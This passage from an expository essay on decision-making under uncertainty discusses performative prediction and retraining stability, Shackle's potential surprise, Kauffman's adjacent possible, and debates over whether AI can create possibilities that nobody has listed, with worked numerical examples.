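One reply is that training on enough varied data leaves few situations that are really new. The assumptions behind a training method do not limit what the trained model can do. Large language models can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in their instructions, which is called in-context learning. The contracts experiment shows that some can also adjust their behaviour after a few failures.

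Lehman and colleagues concede much of this. They describe in-context learning as a form of meta-learning that emerges from training, and they call the failures of current models "a moving target". One of their examples is the ARC puzzles, which require skills that are rare in training data. Language models failed at these puzzles until shortly before the paper was written, and the strongest models have since largely mastered later versions too.

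Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that computer scientists struggle to explain why some models do so well on new data, but argues that a good record can justify trust without an explanation. The program AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high proportion of the predictions have proved highly accurate when compared with data. It is therefore reasonable to believe its next prediction. Because this argument relies on similar cases, it gives more support for trusting the program on another protein than on a different kind of task.

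It is therefore no longer accurate to describe learned systems in general as fragile in new situations, and the formalism does not prevent broad generalisation. However, the training objective does not guarantee good decisions or calibrated confidence on data from a different source, and the theorems of Fang and colleagues show that no detector can make up for this without assumptions about what is missing from the training data. The point about responding to novelty still holds for a detector alone, but it is weaker for language models because the text they learn from contains plenty of advice about what to do in unfamiliar situations, including not eating unknown mushrooms.

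A small sample of results from the new setting can show whether the old confidence figures still hold. Suppose a user checks 50 answers that a model gave with a confidence of 0.9 and finds that 35 are right. If the model were still calibrated, about 45 should be right, and fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would have 35 or fewer right answers. But 50 answers reveal little about a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases, and the sample goes out of date if people's use of the model changes the cases it is given.

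## Predicting when the prediction changes the outcome

The bread distributor's order does not change the chance of rain, but many forecasters can affect the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. The list of outcomes is still complete, since the borrower either repays or defaults, but acting on the forecast changes the probability of each.

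*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well, which makes the forecast self-defeating. A hospital that judged the models only by how often they were right would prefer the mortality model, even though the readmission model helped a patient and the mortality model did not.

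### When a public forecast can still be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast and so make it false. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*).

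Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share *p* of the vote, and some supporters stay at home if the candidate looks safe. The actual share is

*R*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*.

If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 46 per cent, but if the pollster publishes 50 per cent, the forecast comes true. A forecast that equals the result it causes is called a fixed point of *R*.

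*R* has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low. The result minus the forecast is therefore zero or more when the forecast is 0, and zero or less when the forecast is 1. Since this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1.

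This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but the pollster still has to know *R*, and there may be several fixed points. Suppose the customers of a weak bank read a forecast of its chance of surviving. If the forecast is above one half, they leave their money in and the bank survives. If it is below one half, they withdraw it and the bank fails. At exactly one half, the bank survives half the time. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all correct, so a forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank.

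In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always learn to make calibrated predictions, however people respond, if the outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may randomise. Perdomo also proved that such predictions can be as inaccurate as possible. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, which is more than any other forecast would have had, and a forecast of 1 would have had no error.

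### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues carried the idea over to machine learning, where the forecaster deploys a model that makes many predictions. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map *D*(θ) gives the distribution of the data that appear after someone deploys that model. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for the model's prediction on a piece of data *z*, then the performative risk is

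PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) when *z* comes from *D*(θ).

Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data that test them. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model produces.

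Anyone can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after deploying it, finding the model that best fits those data and seeing whether it differs from the one in use. Optimality is much harder to check. It depends on how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment give no reason to change them.

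Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data, deploying it and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of the data moves when θ changes by one unit. This is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ varies, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes.

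The condition comes from comparing two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped.

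### A self-consistent forecast that is not the best one

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays promising videos more prominently. Suppose the average viewing time is 10 + 0.5θ minutes when the platform predicts θ minutes. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for any fixed set of data is the average. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ each time:

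10 → 15 → 17.5 → 18.75 → …

The predictions approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be less than 1. If only the average moves, ε is 0.5, and each round halves the distance to 20.

With 1.2 in place of 0.5, retraining from 10 gives 22, 36.4 and 53.68, and the predictions keep growing. The equation's fixed point is now −50 minutes, and retraining moves the predictions away from it.

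Now go back to 0.5 and suppose that the variance of viewing time is 4θ, because promotion brings in viewers with more varied tastes. The average is the same as before, so retraining still leads to 20. The performative risk is the variance plus the square of the average error:

PR(θ) = 4θ + (10 − 0.5θ)².

| Prediction | Average viewing time | Variance | Squared average error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
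| 10 | 15 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| 12 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 18 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Risk is lowest at a prediction of 12, which is 4 minutes too low on average. The platform would never learn this from data collected while predicting 20. On those data, a prediction of 12 has a loss of 80 + 8², or 144, and looks far worse than 20. Its loss once deployed is only 64, because deploying it changes the audience.

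Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means predicting better under current conditions. Whether 12 is the better forecast depends on what the forecast is for. It would mislead an advertiser who wants to know how long people will watch. Its squared error is lower partly because the platform has made its viewers easier to predict.

### When retraining does not settle

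Some responses have no fixed point. Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is one half or less, and that all the pupils it helps graduate but no others do. Then no forecast can be right, because pupils with a forecast of one half or less all graduate and the rest all fail to. If the school starts by forecasting 0 for everyone and retrains each year on the previous year's pupils, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Real responses are less extreme, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin schools in which the chance of graduating jumped at the cut-off for help.

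The school can stop the large swings by keeping its old data. If it trains on all years equally, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching one half. Farina and Perdomo proved a general result of this kind in terms of regret, the difference between the total loss of a sequence of models and the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If a training method keeps the average regret close to zero, then choosing at random among all the models it has produced is nearly stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data that those models produced together.

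This holds for any response, including one with jumps, whereas a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. But the comparison still uses the data that the models produced, so the result does not guarantee a low performative risk. A low performative risk also does not guarantee a good result for the people concerned. The school's forecasts near one half have the lowest possible squared error, and about half of its pupils fail. If it had kept predicting 0, its forecasts would have had the highest possible error, but every pupil would have graduated.

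Hardt also remedies strong feedback by penalising large predictions. In the video example with 1.2, adding a penalty of θ² to the squared error changes the retraining rule to (10 + 1.2θ) ÷ 2. The predictions now converge to 12.5, although viewers then watch for 25 minutes on average. The predictions are too low, but they still rank the videos correctly. A video that would get 20 minutes on its merits, instead of 10, gets a prediction of 25. This is enough for a platform that only needs to decide which video to show first. Hardt's proof assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and that the best prediction for each new set of data is a straight-line function of the previous one.

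The same mathematics applies to language models trained on text written by earlier models. Suppose a fraction λ of the new training text in each round comes from the latest model and the rest from people. Hardt showed that each round multiplies the difference between the model's probabilities and those of human text by λ. If the model writes 90 per cent of the text, the difference falls below 1 per cent of its original size after 44 rounds.

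Progress is far slower if developers keep all the old text and add to it. If generated text still makes up 90 per cent of each addition, halving the difference eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If all the new text is generated, the model stays where it started.

These theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training. A real training set is finite, so rare words and ideas can disappear from one round to the next, which is one reason other researchers have warned of "model collapse". Hardt's calculation also holds human text fixed, but that text would change if people began to write like the models.

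### Learning the response from trial deployments

All of these calculations need some knowledge of *D*(θ), and data from one model are not enough to provide it. Suppose the platform has always predicted 10 minutes and people have watched for 15 on average. The average might be 10 + 0.5θ, or it might be 15 whatever the platform predicts. Both hypotheses fit the observed average exactly, so if they also imply the same spread, the odds between them under Bayes' rule stay equal to the prior odds, however many viewers the platform observes.

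A trial with a prediction of 12 can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the average viewing time will be 16 minutes under one and 15 under the other. Viewing times vary a lot, so the platform needs about 1,400 viewers at each setting to measure the difference to within half a minute. If it also finds variances of 40 and 48, and assumes that the average and the variance both change linearly with the prediction, it can calculate the risk of every other prediction and choose 12 without trying 20.

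Ordinary retraining can supply the same information. Hardt points out that the platform can calculate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. If they predict 10, 15 and 17.5, the strength is (17.5 − 15) ÷ (15 − 10), or 0.5, and the platform can go straight to the stable prediction of 20. This works even when retraining would diverge.

The effect of a prediction on the outcome is harder to isolate when the prediction is about an individual. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, like giving a drug in a trial. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that analysts can then include the old prediction as an input when they model the outcome. This may fail if the old model always gave the same prediction to patients with the same symptoms, because analysts cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the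 effect of the symptoms. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves the problem. Randomness is easy to justify for videos, but not where a false prediction of death could end a patient's treatment.

A Bayesian can fit this into the usual decision table by making each state describe how people would respond to every available forecast. The forecaster then assigns a probability to each possible response and works out which trials are worth running. In principle this solves the problem completely, and the video platform could do it. But if the hospital cannot run trials, its choice may depend entirely on a prior over responses that nobody has observed, and several such priors may be equally defensible. The hospital then faces ambiguity about how people will respond, even though the possible outcomes, life and death, are simple.

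### How far search rankings steer clicks

A search engine puts the results it predicts people will want near the top, and people tend to click on results placed there. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without the search companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results before the user saw them. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people during their everyday searches, nearly all on Google.

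When the extension swapped the top two results, the share of clicks going to Google's first choice fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Swapping the first choice with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. The effect was larger still on pages with a shopping box (only about 3 per cent of the total), where moving the first choice down one place and showing adverts and shopping boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

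In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to performatively stable. A company that checked only whether its top result was the most popular would have seemed to confirm any of them. But the rankings were not equally good. Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there. Relevance therefore affected clicks too, and an experiment was needed to separate its effect from that of position.

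The random assignment makes this strong evidence that position affects clicks. The exact figures are less certain for other people because the researchers recruited the participants personally. However, the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place move in Britain. The experiment measured only clicks, not whether people found what they needed.

### Option prices before and after the 1987 crash

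The best-known historical case comes from finance. A share option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price on or before a given date. The Black–Scholes model calculates what an option should cost, mainly from the share's current price and its volatility (how much that price tends to move). The model assumes that prices move smoothly and that volatility stays constant.

The option pricing model fitted prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange well between 1973 and 1987. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option pricing "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics" (quoted in MacKenzie, 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*). In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded from the exchange's history that the theory had helped create the pattern it described. Traders used the model to look for underpriced or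 overpriced options, and their buying and selling moved prices towards the model's figures. The market also changed in ways that made the model's assumptions more accurate.

Using the model could also undermine it. People who hedge with it buy or sell shares to offset the risk of their options. Some hedges require selling as prices fall, and if enough people sell at once, they push prices down further and break the model's assumption that prices move smoothly. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, give the crash of 19 October 1987 as their main example. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 23 per cent that day, a fall that is practically impossible under the model. Since then, options that protect against a steep fall have generally cost more than the model implies with a single figure for volatility.

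This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the search experiment, because there was no comparison exchange where traders didn't use the model. Prices might have moved towards the model's figures anyway as trading became cheaper and more competitive, and economists dispute how much of the crash hedging caused. Brisset has since re-examined MacKenzie and Millo's account. The change after 1987 still counts against the idea that the model described a permanent law of option prices.

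### A stable response and a fixed list

The options market also violates Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Traders using the same formula in 1986 and 1988 faced different prices, because by 1988 the people they traded with remembered the 1987 crash.

A forecaster who assumes that the response is stable can be badly wrong if it changes. Suppose the video platform's prediction moves from 10 minutes to 15, and then viewers' basic interest rises from 10 minutes to 12 for an unrelated reason. The next model predicts 19.5 instead of 17.5. The three-model calculation now gives a feedback of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and a stable prediction of 60 minutes when the correct value is 24. Some newer results allow the response to change. Farina and Perdomo extend theirs to responses that depend on every model deployed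 so far, and Hardt shows that retraining can still settle if the response eventually does.

These extensions still assign probability only to outcomes that someone has listed in advance. In the video example, every outcome is a number of minutes watched. If creators react to the platform's forecasts by inventing something that people play instead of watch, no value of θ gives it any probability.

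## When actions create new possibilities

Suppose the bread distributor sells its shops and buys vans to deliver bread to people's homes. Customers soon ask the drivers to carry parcels to other customers, and by the end of the year the parcels earn more than the bread. The distributor had not thought of a parcel business when it bought the vans, and that business could not have happened without them. Buying the vans added an outcome nobody had listed, whereas a performative forecast changes the chances of outcomes already listed.

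### Decisions that destroy their own conditions

Shackle built his theory of choice around decisions like this one. He called them crucial, or self-destructive, experiments, because carrying one out destroys the circumstances that led to it. If the vans lose money, the distributor can open shops again, but the old customers will have found another baker and rivals will have learned from the attempt. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, remarks that people can marry several times, but never in the same circumstances. So nobody can build up a record of similar cases.

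On this account, a crucial decision removes some possibilities, adds others and alters the rest. Derbyshire's main example is Britain's response to Covid-19 in early 2020. The government delayed a strict quarantine by about two weeks while it modelled the epidemic. Infections grew exponentially during the delay, so the government lost the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives.

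The example shows that a delay can be irreversible, but not that it can produce outcomes nobody could have listed, since the models were about an uncontrolled epidemic. A standard decision tree can represent a lost option by having no branch that leads back to it, but nobody could have drawn a branch for the parcel business before imagining it.

### Potential surprise

Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by disbelief. In his scheme, people rate how surprised they would be if an outcome happened, given how the world looks to them now. Zero means nothing seems to prevent it, and the top rating, say 10, means it seems impossible.

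Suppose the distributor at first expects either weekly or daily bread orders and allows for "something else", and then thinks of parcels.

| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weekly orders | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly daily orders | 0.40 | 0.27 | 2 | 2 |
| Parcels | – | 0.30 | – | 1 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 |

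Probabilities must add up to one, so giving parcels 0.3 means lowering the other entries by 0.3 in total. "Something else" had only 0.1, so at least 0.2 must come from the other possibilities. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so the distributor can give parcels a 1 and leave the other figures unchanged. The surprise of "daily orders or parcels" is the smaller of the two figures, 1, because only one of the two events has to happen. The old figures change only if the new possibility affects the reasons behind them, for example if parcels would take up the time that drivers need for daily deliveries.

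Derbyshire considers this the main advantage over a catch-all with a probability. Lowering the old probabilities to make room for a new one could make a serious danger look too unlikely to worry about. A Bayesian would answer that lowering them is correct, because if parcels really have a 30 per cent chance, weekly orders were always less likely than they seemed.

Potential surprise also discards useful information when the odds are known. On a fair die, rolling a one and rolling any other number both have a potential surprise of zero, so someone who used only this measure would see no reason to prefer Ellsberg's bet on England to a bet on Australia.

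Shackle's decision-maker chooses between acts by picking, for each act, the gain and the loss that most hold their attention because each is large without being too surprising. In Derbyshire's illustration, an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment focuses on a loss of $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and a gain of $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur then compares this pair with the pairs for other investments. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, stress that Shackle rejected both weighting outcomes by probability and adding up scores across them.

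But "something else" has no particular gain or loss, so it cannot belong to either half of a pair. Potential surprise makes it easy to add a possibility once someone has thought of it. Before then, potential surprise guides the choice no better than a catch-all does.

There is some evidence that asking about surprise widens people's thinking. In a randomised trial by Derbyshire and colleagues, people gave more extreme values when asked for surprising values than when asked for extreme but still probable ones. The trial did not test Shackle's rule for choosing. According to Earl and Littleboy (2014), reviewers praised Shackle's theory in 1949, but interest in it had nearly disappeared by 1961. It now looks like an early theory of the kind that measures uncertainty with numbers that need not add up to one.

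### The adjacent possible

The American biologist Stuart Kauffman describes how new possibilities arise one step at a time. In chemistry, his "adjacent possible" is the set of molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual" (quoted in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). When one of these molecules forms, it can take part in further reactions that bring more molecules within reach.

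A biological example is the swim bladder, a sac that lets a fish float at a constant depth. Palaeontologists believe it evolved from the lungs of lungfish, after water got into a lung and the mixture of air and water happened to help with buoyancy. Kauffman's *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) explains that swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once lungfish existed, but not before there were organisms with many cells. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) points out that such a change can also create a place for other species to live, even though natural selection did not favour the change for that reason. A parasite might live in swim bladders.

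A simple equation describes how fast the number of things can grow. If *M* things exist now, and any group of *i* of them combines into something new with probability α to the power *i*, the expected number of new things at the next step is

Σ αⁱ × (number of groups of size *i*) = (1 + α)ᴹ − 1.

If α is 0.1, ten things produce one or two new ones at the next step, fifty produce about 116, and a hundred produce about 13,800. The equation predicts how many new things will appear, but not what they will be.

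### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli make a stronger claim, which is that nobody can list the possibilities in advance even in principle. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, add that nobody in 1690 could have used one to short an electrical connection. Their argument has four steps:

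1. The number of uses is indefinite, because it depends on people's goals and on what other objects exist.
2. The uses have no natural order, so nobody can work through them one after another.
3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not imply that its corners will crack coconuts.
4. The uses therefore do not form a set that mathematics can handle. Without a set of possible outcomes, nobody can define probabilities.

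They apply the same reasoning to evolution, where serving as a float was one of an indefinite number of possible new uses for the lung. They describe their argument as a conceptual demonstration, not a mathematical proof.

The fourth step does not follow from the others, because probability does not require a list. A van may arrive at any instant between nine and ten, and no list could contain all those instants, but the chance that it arrives before half past nine is still well defined. Kauffman and Roli reply that people can write any real number with symbols they already have, whereas the symbols for future uses do not exist yet.

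People can describe new things using existing letters, though. A simple program could print every possible English text of up to a thousand characters, and one of them would explain how to short an electrical connection with a screwdriver. Someone in 1690 could not have told that text from the nonsense around it, because they lacked the concept of an electrical connection. Kauffman and Roli make a similar point about Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where only a reader can give a book meaning. The example supports their first and third steps, but it makes the problem one of understanding rather than set theory.

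### Not listed, too many to list, impossible to list

Three different problems can leave a list incomplete.

| Problem | Example | What is missing | Are probabilities available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | A flood that closes the only road | Attention | Yes, once someone thinks of it |
| Too many to list | Proteins 200 amino acids long | Time and computing power | Yes, from a formula or for whole groups |
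| Impossible to list | Uses of a screwdriver in 1,000 years | Concepts that nobody has yet | Only for broad descriptions |

The protein example comes from Kauffman and Roli. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. If each of the 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe had made one protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds since the universe began, they would have made only about 10¹⁴⁰. Kauffman and Roli say that making every possible protein would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe, but their figures give about 10¹²⁰.

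This problem differs from the screwdriver one because every possible protein can be described, even though most will never exist. Anyone can describe the whole set in a sentence, and a short program could print all the sequences in alphabetical order, given enough time. If each sequence is equally likely, the chance that the first amino acid is a particular kind is 1 in 20.

Writers on evolution do not always say what kind of impossibility they mean. *Biocosmology* (2022) concludes that writing deterministic laws for the development of life is at least practically impossible, and notes that some people consider it impossible in principle. Kauffman and Roli say they mean "human impossibility". What cannot be listed would then depend on who is making the list and what concepts they have.

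### What a coarse list leaves out

A Bayesian can accept all of this and still make a complete list of outcomes. Whatever anyone later invents, the vans will either make a profit or not, so the distributor can put the chance of profit at 0.6. Someone could also estimate the chance that a lineage of fish will evolve a new use for its lungs within ten million years, without saying what the use will be. The equation for the adjacent possible is a forecast of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with Kauffman and Roli's claim that numbers do not apply to the emergence of new functions.

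They considered a similar objection, that an approximate theory might predict some features of evolution and miss others. They answered that nobody could estimate the error without the full set of possibilities. This is too strong, because a forecaster can estimate the error of broad predictions by checking them against what happens. A bank's forecasts of which ventures will make a profit can be well calibrated, even if the bank never imagined how half of them would earn their money.

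Coarse probabilities are all that some people need. A bank lending to the distributor mainly cares whether the distributor will repay, and it may have records of a thousand similar loans. The distributor has to decide what to buy. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that customers will want some new service, and that these are the results in thousands of dollars:

| Act | New service needs vans | New service needs shops | No new service |
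|---|---|---|---|
| Buy vans | 30 | −10 | 0 |
| Keep shops | −10 | 30 | 0 |

If every new service needs vans, buying them has an expected value of 0.6 × 30, or 18. If every new service needs shops, it is 0.6 × −10, or −6. Keeping the shops has the same range, from −6 to 18. Even if 0.6 is exactly right, it may not favour either act. The distributor can divide the 0.6 between the first two columns, but may have little evidence for any particular division. Because the list is complete again, the distributor now faces ambiguity rather than unawareness.

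The details matter even more for plans. The distributor cannot plan today to hire a night driver if parcels become popular, because nobody has thought of parcels. The distributor therefore cannot meet Savage's ideal of choosing one plan that covers every state, even though "profit or no profit" covers every outcome.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that personal probabilities cover the cases Knight had in mind. Rindova and Courtney (2020), in *To Shape or Adapt*, point out that he also conceded that calculation probably misses the creative side of how people face the unknown, as Knight had argued. Arrow concluded that in that case "no theory can be formulated". Rindova and Courtney object that economists went on to study the choice between known options and neglected how people come up with options. The coarse list supports their complaint, since it helps people compare acts but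 not think of them.

Coarse categories can also become unclear. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (Devereaux and Koppl, 2024) describes three degrees of novelty. In the mildest, a familiar quantity takes a new value, as when bread sales reach a record. In the next, the model needs a new variable, such as the number of parcels. In the most severe, the theory behind the model has to change. "Profit or no profit" remains clear in all three cases as long as people still keep accounts. But if someone had asked in 1990 whether people would buy more cameras in 2020, the answer would have depended on whether a phone counts as a camera.

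### Whether AI escapes the problem

Businesses increasingly use AI to make predictions, so management scholars have asked whether it also helps with possibilities that nobody has listed. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) divide Knightian uncertainty into four problems. An entrepreneur may lack relevant facts (actor ignorance), the outcome may not be settled yet (practical indeterminism), people may do something new (agentic novelty), and rivals may react to one another's reactions (competitive recursion). They argue that AI helps entrepreneurs only as far as it can handle these problems, and that computational irreducibility limits how far it can. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running it step by step.

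Irreducibility is a real limit on prediction, but it mostly does not involve missing possibilities. A program might have to run for a year before it prints either 0 or 1. Nobody can predict which it will print, but both possible results are known and anyone can assign probabilities to them. People face this limit as well as machines. Agentic novelty is the problem that most resembles the parcel business, and irreducibility alone does not show that AI must fail at it.

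*Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) is a reply to the article. Townsend and colleagues ask what Knight's idea implies for AI, whereas Ramoglou and colleagues hold that AI should change how people understand the idea. Their view is worth considering because, if the possibilities that can be listed depend on who is listing them, a system that thinks of more possibilities turns some unawareness into ambiguity or even risk. But total unawareness may not fall, because such systems also act and help people invent things, which creates new possibilities for everyone else.

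In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Felin and Holweg argue that AI cannot produce new knowledge because it learns only from past data, whereas people can hold beliefs that go beyond the data and run experiments to test them. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1903 inventors had failed for centuries, and Otto Lilienthal had died trying. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people could not either. Lord Kelvin called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. After Samuel Langley's public failure that year, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks later. Felin and Holweg conclude that, given the evidence available before then, no rational Bayesian should have believed in flight.

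People had imagined flight for centuries, though, so it was already a listed possibility, and they disagreed only about how likely it was. A Bayesian who thought it unlikely could still have had good reason to try. If a series of experiments lowers utility by 1 unit and success raises it by 500, the experiments are worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 500. Felin and Holweg also acknowledge that they chose a case in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true. A fair count would include the inventors who were equally confident about perpetual-motion machines and failed.

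They are more convincing about which data to collect. LeConte's birds were relevant only on the theory that weight prevents flight, and an inventor with a theory about wings or control would run different tests. Bayes' rule can help choose the most informative test of the hypotheses on a list, but someone has to propose the hypotheses first. Recent results can test the part of their argument about whether a machine can propose them.

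### Mathematical proofs as evidence

In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a verification of the proof that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library published on 21 November. Lean is a formal language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

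This refutes Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model cannot produce new knowledge or solve new problems. The proof could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found one. Kauffman and Roli might reply that a theorem adds no information to the axioms. That is true in a logical sense, but it would also mean that human mathematicians have never discovered anything.

Other critics make a narrower claim. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) accepts that language models can prove new theorems from established premises, but denies that they can form original premises from experience. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not "unprestatable". A process is unprestatable if nobody can say in advance what its possibilities are, because they change in ways that nobody can predict. Their examples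 of unprestatable processes are evolution and human art.

The proof does not refute this claim, because the possible proofs can be described in advance. Like the proteins, they are too many to list, but Lean's axioms and rules are fixed, so a program could in principle print every string of symbols in order of length, check each one and eventually reach a proof of any theorem that has one. The proof doesn't support the claim either, because the program would also reach every proof that a person has written in Lean.

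The concepts in AI's work would be better evidence. A mathematician who defines a new kind of object changes what others think of trying, even if anyone could rewrite the definition in the old symbols. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether its definitions have this effect. It would also help to know whether mathematicians go on to ask questions they could not have asked before.

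An AI's fixed set of outputs does not settle whether its writing is unprestatable. A model that writes 1,000 fragments of text, choosing each from 100,000, can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. That set is enormous but fixed, as is the set of texts a person can type on a keyboard. If human writing is unprestatable because of what readers find in it and do with it, a machine's writing may be too.

Kauffman and Roli go further and conclude that general artificial intelligence is impossible, partly because nobody can list the uses of things in advance. However, a person who wedges a door open with a screwdriver only has to find one use that works, not list them all. The lack of a list limits anyone who wants to forecast every invention, but it does not stop a person or a machine from inventing something. Things can also open new possibilities without being creative, as the distributor's vans did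 when they made the parcel business possible.

### Acting in categories that others lack

A possibility can also be missing from one party's list because only the other party has the concept for it. Brunnermeier (2026) calls this asymmetric understanding in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers. It differs from asymmetric information, where one side knows a fact that the other does not. The seller of a used van may know that its gearbox is failing, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can ask about it. An AI agent that buys loans might sort borrowers by a pattern that spans thousands of figures and that people have no concept for. The people selling the loans could not ask about the pattern, and the agent could not explain it in terms they would understand.

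Devereaux and Koppl reach the related conclusion, without relying on AI, that two people can know they disagree and both be reasonable when new possibilities keep appearing and each person sees only some of them. In standard models, by contrast, everyone shares one list of states, and people who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing.

Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as a speculative danger and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh its risks. The size of the gap in understanding also varies between AI systems. Agents built on language models learn from human writing, so they probably share many human categories. Trading programs that learn by trial and error to maximise profit are less likely to share them.

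People who deal with such an agent can still use a coarse list of outcomes, since the agent will either sell or not sell. But accurate forecasts for each agent can hide a danger to the whole market. Suppose a regulator observes that each of 100 funds sells everything on 1 per cent of days. If the funds decide independently, the chance that all 100 sell on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If they all react to the same pattern, which the regulator has no concept for, the chance is 1 in 100. Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets into segments so that people can still run some of them if the AI agents fail.

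## Choosing when the states are known but the probabilities are not

Suppose the bread distributor has three plans for its savings next year, and each plan's result depends on whether the bread market is good, flat or bad.

| Plan | Good | Flat | Bad |
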